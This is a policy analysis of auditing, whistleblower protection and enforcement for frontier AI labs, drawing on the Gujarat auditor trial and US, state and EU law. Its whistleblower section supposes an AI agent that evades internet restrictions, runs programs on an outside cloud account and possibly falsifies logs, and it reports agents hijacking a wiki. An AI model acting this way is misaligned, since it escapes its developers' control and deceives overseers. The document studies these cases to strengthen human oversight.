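A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds problems. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the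 measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory.
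- In the second year, they paid more accurate auditors more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too were less likely to report a false pass under the reformed one. The difference therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

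Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The more honest audits might have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay, for instance, would not stop an auditor from accepting a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

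There is also more room for reasonable disagreement about whether a frontier AI model is dangerous than about how much a factory chimney pollutes, which engineers can measure with the same instruments. The Gujarat results are therefore most relevant to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether the lab ran a test, what score the model got and whether anyone reviewed its code.

Company auditing changed less radically after Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who can audit, investigates their work and can fine them. The act also restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress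 did not adopt this. Companies still pay their own auditors, and as of 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing of IVOs resembles the American approach after Enron. Developers would still hire their assessors, but the government could remove bad ones, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. Compliance auditors would not need a licence.

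Relying on a few clients is a particular danger in this field. Brundage and colleagues say other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An organisation whose only income came from auditing six frontier labs, each paying the same, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest several alternatives to payment by the lab, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by the regulator, but say the evidence is too limited to recommend one.

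### Auditing the example lab

Suppose a law counts the example lab as large and requires an annual audit of compliance and adequacy. The regulator should appoint the auditor, because a secretive lab has an incentive to choose a lenient one. The regulator could draw a name at random from a list of licensed organisations and keep that auditor for three years. The lab could object if the auditor had a conflict of interest, such as staff who own shares in a rival.

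The lab could fairly complain about secrecy, since an auditor it did not choose might also work for its competitors. The law could bar the lab's auditors from auditing a rival for a year afterwards. Only one or two of them would need to see the details of the lab's training method, and they could do so at its office.

The lab should pay for the audit, but through the regulator. New York already plans to divide its regulator's costs among large developers, and a similar levy could pay auditors a flat rate. A second team would check the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If the audit cost $1.5 million and the second team repeated a fifth of it for $300,000, the total would be about 0.4% of the lab's average yearly spending on AI.

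The auditor would need access to the model, its training and activity logs, and the lab's computing bills and staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building an assessment around a developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. The lab's quarterly filing already contains several such claims.

The lab reported that a person had reviewed 65% of the 2,400 changes that the model made to training code, or 1,560. The auditor could pick 30 of those at random and ask to see evidence of each review. If one in ten of the 1,560 records were false, the sample would include at least one false record about 96% of the time. To check the monitor, the auditor could run new staged attacks that the lab's staff had not seen. Checking the decision to keep using a model with dangerous hacking ability would take more judgement, and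 the auditor would have to interview the people who made that decision.

A permanent team like METR's at Anthropic would be a heavy burden for such a small lab. Six evaluators would equal 12% of the example lab's staff, compared with about 0.1% at a company of 5,300 people. Two people visiting for several weeks a year, with the right to return unannounced, would be more proportionate. The regulator could require a longer stay after a serious incident or a large jump in the model's abilities.

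The full report should go to the regulator and the lab's board on the same day, before the lab's managers can ask for changes. The lab could correct factual errors afterwards and attach its comments. The public should get the auditor's conclusions on compliance and adequacy, the assurance level, and a list of anything the lab refused to show. The lab could redact technical details, but the auditor should have the same right as METR to disclose whether the conclusions depend on what was redacted.

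## Protecting and rewarding staff who report

An auditor who visits the example lab for a few weeks a year will miss much of what happens there, while its 50 employees see the model at work every day. At a company with products, outsiders sometimes find problems themselves. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). At a lab that keeps its model to itself, an employee may be the only person able and willing to tell outsiders about a problem.

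Employees may also notice a problem before it causes harm. On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two of its employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that, according to the letter, executives defended quick testing as necessary to keep releases on schedule.

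The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists, industry regulators and stock analysts found many of the others, but they had public accounts and traded shares to work with. They would have much less information about the example lab, so its staff would probably matter more.

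Among the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The law offers some protection against this, but much of it depends on whether the employer is a listed company.

### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars companies that report to the SEC from punishing employees who raise suspected securities fraud and some other kinds of fraud. The act covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The example lab does not report to the SEC, so its staff have no direct protection under the act.

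This limit has mattered in practice. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an advocacy group's analysis, cites a complaint by two senators that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases were dismissed. Many of the workers had worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010.

The Supreme Court widened the act further in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), holding that it also protects employees of a reporting company's private contractors. The two plaintiffs had worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds reported to the SEC but had no employees of their own, so protecting only a reporting company's own employees would have left almost nobody able to report fraud in the funds safely.

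That ruling is unlikely to help staff at the example lab, which buys chips from listed companies and takes their money but does no work for them. If the lab ran a research project for a listed drug company, an employee who reported fraud in that project might have a case. They would not have one for reporting a dangerous model, since that is not a report of fraud.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more useful because its SEC whistleblower programme accepts tips about private companies. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including one award of nearly $279 million.

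But the tip has to concern a violation of securities law. If the example lab's founders told investors that they had never lost control of a model, and knew this was false, an employee could report a possible breach of Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. If the founders had not mentioned the subject, there would probably be no violation to report and no award.

Dodd-Frank also has its own ban on retaliation, with double back pay, but it covers only employees who report to the SEC before the retaliation. Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty, a listed property company, about suspected securities violations, and said the company fired him soon afterwards. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not contacted the SEC.

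An employee of a listed company who goes to a manager first can still use Sarbanes-Oxley. At the example lab, an employee who does the same has neither law to rely on until the SEC has the report. That employee is therefore safest writing to the SEC before telling anyone who could fix the problem, which is a poor incentive if an AI agent is misbehaving at that moment.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding people who want to contact the SEC about a possible violation. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 to settle a case under this rule without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its exit agreements had let departing staff talk to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. For a lab with $8 billion, the publicity would probably hurt more than a penalty of that size. The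 rule also doesn't protect an employee who wants to tell a safety regulator about a dangerous model when no securities violation is involved.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and unlisted shares

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 showed how much pressure a private company can put on people who have already left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. OpenAI released former staff from the promise, and Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause that put their equity at risk and that the company had never taken any back.

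In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The following month, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken Rule 21F-17.

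Listed companies use confidentiality agreements too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes frustration among London staff at DeepMind, whose parent company is listed, over legally binding restrictions on what they can say.

Staff at a private company depend on it to turn their shares into money. People who leave a listed company can usually sell vested shares through a broker, but those who leave a private lab generally have to wait until the lab arranges a sale or approves a buyer. Vox reported that OpenAI's documents let the company exclude former staff from such sales. A lab with that power can leave a critic out of every sale without having to explain why, so it does not need to cancel the critic's shares.

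Suppose an employee owns 0.1% of the example lab. If the lab is worth the $8 billion it has raised, that stake is worth $8 million on paper, which could easily be most of the employee's wealth. The employee might wait many years for a public offering, since the lab doesn't need one.

### California's protection for safety staff

The ban on retaliation in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue and whether or not it is publicly listed, so it already covers the example lab. But it protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In a lab of 50 people, five might qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed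 eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not protect an employee who expects a model to injure ten people, because the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties.

Other employees have to rely on Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, a general law that protects people who report suspected legal violations. It could protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that the lab had broken SB 53, but not one who reported a danger that broke no law.

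SB 53 also limits the recipients of the report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects incident reports and must accept them from the public. A safety researcher who used the public form to report a danger, without alleging any violation, might not be protected. Adding the office to the list would be an easy correction.

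The rules for lawsuits protect staff better. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. A court can also order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak up.

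A large frontier developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. It has to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The example lab has no revenue, so it would not have to set up this channel.

SB 53 does not protect employees who go to journalists or outside research groups. This limit mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports their concern that the dismissals could discourage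 others from raising problems and working with independent experts.

Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan reports that he also thought there probably should not be one, though he had no firm view on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers. Outsiders still do not know exactly what the researchers shared, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punished whistleblowing. But it must have shown staff elsewhere how much they risk by talking to someone the law does not list.

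### New York's general law

New York's RAISE Act has no clause protecting employees. The final text from the New York State Senate lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, so an employee could use that route. The office may review these reports but does not have to. The act gives nobody a right to sue over violations, but it leaves rights under other laws intact.

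Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report either a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They generally have to try to tell their employer first, except in cases such as imminent danger. The danger does not have to involve 50 casualties, and the law covers every job in the company. An engineer at a New York lab may therefore have more protection under this law, which never mentions AI, than a California engineer has under SB 53.

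### The federal bills

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections, although the June draft it grew out of had some. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Section 113 of that draft would have barred retaliation against employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal law related to AI.

The bill creates a confidential way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An employee could use it, but the bill would not stop the lab from firing someone it identified as the source.

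State protection would probably survive if the bill passed. The bill spares state laws of general application, which should include California's Section 1102.5 and New York's Section 740. SB 53's employee clauses don't qualify for that exception because they apply only to AI developers. They would probably survive anyway, because they cover what staff disclose, and the bill's preemption clause concerns disclosure and reporting by developers.

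A separate bill would fill the federal gap. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues of both parties, covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any employer, with no test of revenue, listing or computing power. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
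- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The report could go to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the complaint within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. A company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration.

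The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still considered the amendment the original bill's best chance of a vote.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several changes. They would delete the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They would cover people at outside testing organisations, who may see serious problems inside a lab that doesn't employ them. They would protect visa holders from threats to their immigration status. They would also prohibit agreements that discourage reporting. The current text overrides such agreements, but an employee who does not know this may still obey one.

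They propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, but the example lab has no revenue, so its maximum fine would be zero. Setting the maximum at the higher of 1% of revenue and a fixed sum, such as $10 million, would solve this.

### Protection in the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader than the American laws in some ways. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff who report breaches of EU law, if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up a confidential internal channel, so the example lab would need one if it were based in the EU, whatever its revenue.

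The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported to the authorities and got no appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It does not offer rewards to people who report.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can send encrypted reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous when answering follow-up questions. But an employee of a lab that has not released its model may not know whether the AI Act covers it, since the Act's text can be read either way. An employee who reasonably believes that it does should be protected.

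### A loss of control at the example lab

Suppose an agent rewriting the example lab's training code gets around its internet restrictions. It opens an account with an outside cloud provider and runs its own programs there for six hours, until an engineer notices and shuts it down. Nobody is injured. The lab's managers fix the restrictions and decide not to tell anyone. The engineer, who maintains the lab's computers in California and is not on the safety team, thinks the authorities should know.

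| Law or bill | Would it protect the engineer? | Who could receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, the lab does not report to the SEC | Nobody, in this case |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the lab may have misled investors | SEC |
| SB 53 | No, though it might protect a colleague on the safety team | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| California's general law | Only if the lab seems to have broken a law | Government agencies, managers |
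| New York's general law | Probably, if the engineer worked there | Public bodies, managers |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Under Secretary |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Possibly | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Probably, if the engineer worked there | AI Office, national authorities, internal channel |

Under current law, the engineer's position is weak. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 did not require the lab to report the incident and the engineer cannot point to a violation. If the agent had also falsified its activity logs to avoid detection, the event might count as deception of the developer. In that case, the lab would violate the law by not reporting the event within 15 days, and California's general law would protect the engineer for reporting the violation.

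A safety researcher at the lab would be better off, but would still need reasonable cause to believe that the agent posed a catastrophic danger, and six hours on a rented server might not be enough to establish that.

The FRONTIER Act would protect the engineer indirectly. It has no injury condition, so the lab would break federal law by staying silent for more than 72 hours, and California's general law covers reports of federal violations. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the engineer could argue that hiding the incident was an inappropriate response to a serious danger, but the lab would reply that it had fixed the fault the same night.

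Even a well-protected engineer might not stay anonymous. If the lab's records show that eight people opened the incident file, and four of them were the managers who decided to keep it quiet, any report with accurate details leaves four suspects. A larger workforce does not guarantee safety either. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly fired its three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

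California exempts employee reports from public records requests, but the attorney general can pass them to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about them each year. If a small lab's staff made only one report in a year, its managers might recognise it from a short description.

A regulator can reduce the risk by not revealing that it has a tip. It could ask all frontier developers whether their agents had opened outside accounts in the past six months, or have the auditor raise the question during a routine visit. Either way, the example lab's managers could not tell whether someone had reported the incident. This works for an incident that has ended, but if the agent were still running somewhere, the regulator would have to act at once, and the engineer would probably be exposed.

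### What rewards could add

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the two federal bills would not pay people for reporting. The case for rewards comes mainly from other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of health care, so this reward is often available there. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain some of this large gap.

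*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, compared regions of the US where court rulings had made whistleblowers' payments more or less generous. Where payments were more generous, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. The rise in that share suggests that money did not mainly attract baseless claims. In 2014, UK financial regulators had advised against rewards because they had seen no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures.

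A reward at the example lab would mostly have to make up for lost shares. Suppose the engineer earns $500,000 a year, has $8 million in unvested shares and spends two years out of work after being fired. Double back pay under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come to $2 million. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, so the engineer might lose most of the $8 million even after winning the case.

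The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the fine, but this would not work under SB 53, because its civil penalties do not apply to a developer with no revenue. A law could instead pay whistleblowers a fixed award from the industry levy that funds the regulator, and require the lab to buy back a wrongly dismissed employee's shares at the price of its last funding round. The buyback would matter even to employees who never report anything, since they would know that the lab could not leave their savings tied up in shares they cannot sell.

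### Leaks and false reports

Labs reasonably fear leaks. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers concerned its infrastructure's architecture, which could help a rival or a spy. A leak could do even more harm to the example lab, which has a single research idea.

Federal trade secret law has offered a compromise since 2016, giving immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Like California's general law, this immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. A drafter could extend it to substantial and specific dangers, while requiring staff to leave out model weights and training code unless the regulator asks for them. Reports to members of Congress would also need a secure channel, because not every office can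 protect technical secrets.

False reports are a smaller problem for a lab that gives regulators good records. The example lab's safety team ran 200 staged attacks last quarter, and an engineer who came across one could honestly mistake it for a real escape. The lab could correct the mistake in a day by producing the test plan. Malicious or obsessive reports also take up a regulator's time. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent roughly 14,000 of them. But a regulator overseeing perhaps 15 frontier developers would have far fewer potential informants, and could check many claims against the labs' logs.

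Protecting reports to the press or outside research groups is harder to justify, because nobody can take the information back once it spreads. The EU's conditions are a sensible limit, since they give the authorities a chance to act first. In the US, a lab's official auditor would be a safer addition to the list of protected recipients, because the auditor already has access to the lab's secrets and a duty to keep them. If the auditor privately interviewed all 50 employees every year, the engineer could describe the incident without the meeting drawing attention.

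## Enforcing the duties and defending them in court

Suppose a law covers the example lab as a large frontier developer, but the lab files nothing. The regulator can't recall a product, warn customers or take a percentage of revenue. It has to threaten to take away something the lab values, and the threat has to hold up in court, because a lab with $8 billion can afford a long lawsuit.

### What the fines come to

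California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that a large developer commits a violation by failing to file a required document, hiding an incident, making certain false statements or breaking its own safety framework. After a hearing, the state's new AI office can separately charge a developer $1,000 under N.Y. General Business Law for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it.

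The FRONTIER Act would impose penalties of $10,000 a day for not registering and up to $1 million a day for each breach of any other requirement in its reporting section, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could sue and could also ask for an injunction.

| Breach lasting a year | Maximum penalty | Share of $8 billion |
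|---|---|---|
| Not registering in New York, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.005% |
| Not registering under the FRONTIER Act, at $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.05% |
| Four missed internal-use summaries under SB 53 | $4 million | 0.05% |
| Four missed internal-use summaries under the RAISE Act | $10 million | 0.13% |
| One other continuing breach of the FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day | $365 million | 4.6% |

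The New York registration fine is less than the $500,000 salary assumed earlier for one of the lab's engineers. Failing to file the statement also violates the act, so the attorney general could add a penalty of up to $1 million, but the total would be under 0.02% of what the lab has raised.

A fine deters a lab only if the amount times the chance of paying it exceeds what the lab gains by staying silent. Suppose secrecy about its model is worth $50 million to the example lab, perhaps because a rival would otherwise copy its approach. Neither registration fine would deter it, even if the regulator were certain to find out. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would deter it if the chance of paying were about one in seven. These are maximum penalties, though, and a court could order much less.

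The FRONTIER Act's larger penalty also has the advantage of covering every frontier developer. Unlike the state penalties, it could apply to the example lab for hiding an incident even while the lab has no revenue.

The bill leaves unclear which penalty applies to failing to register. The registration duty is in the same section as the million-dollar penalty, so a government lawyer could seek that penalty instead of $10,000 a day. Courts usually apply the more specific clause, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

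### Orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The example lab would be subject to this power as soon as the bill became law.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

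1. The lab normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. It has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

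Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and, normally, new models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the lab's affiliates and anyone who knew about the order and helped the lab break it, which could include a cloud provider.

The Trump administration has already improvised something similar. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, it used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objects that the company got no due process and that the authorities behind the decision were not designed for frontier AI. A similar order would not cut off any customers at the example lab, but it could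 lock out the lab's own foreign researchers. The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Labs still have reason to fear the power. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, a court could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a lab with one model might lose up to 45 days of work on weak evidence. Supporters can reply that a judge might take longer than that to understand the danger. But the power does little to make a lab file its reports, because the Secretary has to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a missing report doesn't meet that standard. A lab that reports nothing also gives the Secretary less evidence for such a finding.

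A more useful order for late filings would bar the lab from starting its next large training run until it files the reports. The regulator could ask a court for this order after warning the lab in writing. If the lab had already rented 30,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost it $1.44 million a day, more than the bill's largest fine for a reporting breach.

### Signatures, money and chips

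An executive who signs a false report can be punished personally, whereas a company's fines are paid with its investors' money. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company that reports to the SEC have had to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully.

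Certification does not guarantee convictions. The first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, denied knowing about its accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. But the fear of signing something false can make executives ask questions. The chief executive of a 50-person lab would also find it harder to claim that nobody had mentioned a loss of control.

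The FRONTIER Act would require signatures from the lab's auditor and, if the lab were large enough to need an IVO, from the IVO's lead assessor. It would not require the lab's executives to sign. A drafter could require the chief executive and the head of research to sign each quarterly filing. They should certify that it is accurate to their knowledge and that the lab has a working system for bringing incidents to them. Without the second statement, executives would be safest knowing as little as possible.

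The law could also put conditions on companies the lab depends on, or restrict how the lab raises money. SEC rules already stop companies with certain fraud convictions or regulatory orders from using Rule 506 to sell shares privately. Congress could extend that bar to frontier developers with overdue safety reports. The bar would also have to cover the general exemption in Section 4(a)(2), or the lab would use that instead. Even then, it might not affect the example lab for years. The lab has $6.5 billion left after its AI spending, enough for 13 years at its average rate if its other costs are small.

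Restricting access to rented computing would take effect much sooner. A law could forbid cloud providers from renting a very large cluster to a developer that the regulator has formally declared in default. The regulator should decide who is in default, because a provider might cut off an honest customer to protect itself, or cut off a competitor to gain an advantage. The restriction would not affect a lab that owned its chips.

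Government contracts are a common lever elsewhere, but they would be useless here until the example lab wanted to sell something to a government.

### When a report is false

A lab may lie in a document it files on time. The FRONTIER Act penalises false information in the registration statement and, for the largest developers, in the reports they file after an IVO assessment. Beyond that, it bans only knowingly false statements in the report that accompanies a release, so the ban would not apply to the example lab's quarterly summaries or incident reports. A general federal law fills most of that gap. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency. That law would not clearly cover a framework that the lab published only on its website. The simplest correction is to extend the ban on false release reports to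 every document the lab files or publishes under the bill, keeping the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A safety report can also become evidence that the lab deceived its investors. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) give the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. State and federal rules required the company to report what had happened, and the full account became public after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed, judging the company's public statements against the regulatory record.

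The court also found Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless" too loose to support a legal claim, because investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But the court could test whether Cruise's claim of "Level 4 autonomy" was true, because an industry standard gives that term a technical definition. A safety law that defines terms such as "loss of control" would make a lab's statements easier to test.

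Suppose the example lab's chief executive tells a fund in April 2028 that the model has shown no dangerous abilities, but the lab's filing for January to March records that the model crossed the lab's own threshold for hacking on 9 February. If the fund invested $267 million because of that assurance, the filing would give it good initial evidence for a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5. Without the filing, the fund might never learn of the test.

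But the claim would be harder to bring than the one against General Motors. Shareholders of a listed company can often use a presumption that false statements affected the market price, while the fund would have to prove that it relied on the statement itself. Plaintiffs in federal securities cases also usually cannot demand internal documents until the judge allows the complaint to proceed. A fund that had seen only the public version of the filing could use the entry about hacking, but not the confidential figures on the monitor's performance. The suit would compensate the fund, but not the owner of a server that the lab's agents had attacked.

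This kind of liability may make reports vaguer. Pao and colleagues, partners at Cooley, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal definition. A regulator that wants useful reports should therefore ask for numbers and dates, which are harder to state vaguely.

### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information about its products or services regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. LawAI, a legal research group, considers AI transparency laws viable but warns that the case law is becoming less predictable.

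The result depends heavily on the test a court applies. The most lenient, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), generally lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Most laws fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

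Elon Musk's companies have brought the two most relevant cases, both against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because companies had to express views on controversial subjects in them. It applied strict scrutiny and told the lower court to block the parts of the law that required them. California later agreed not to enforce those parts.

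In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* adds that xAI had not identified its alleged trade secrets specifically enough to support its separate claim that the law took its property.

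California's victory is provisional. According to Lawfare, Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Bonta told the court that the summaries were "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026), and a supporting brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) asked for the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

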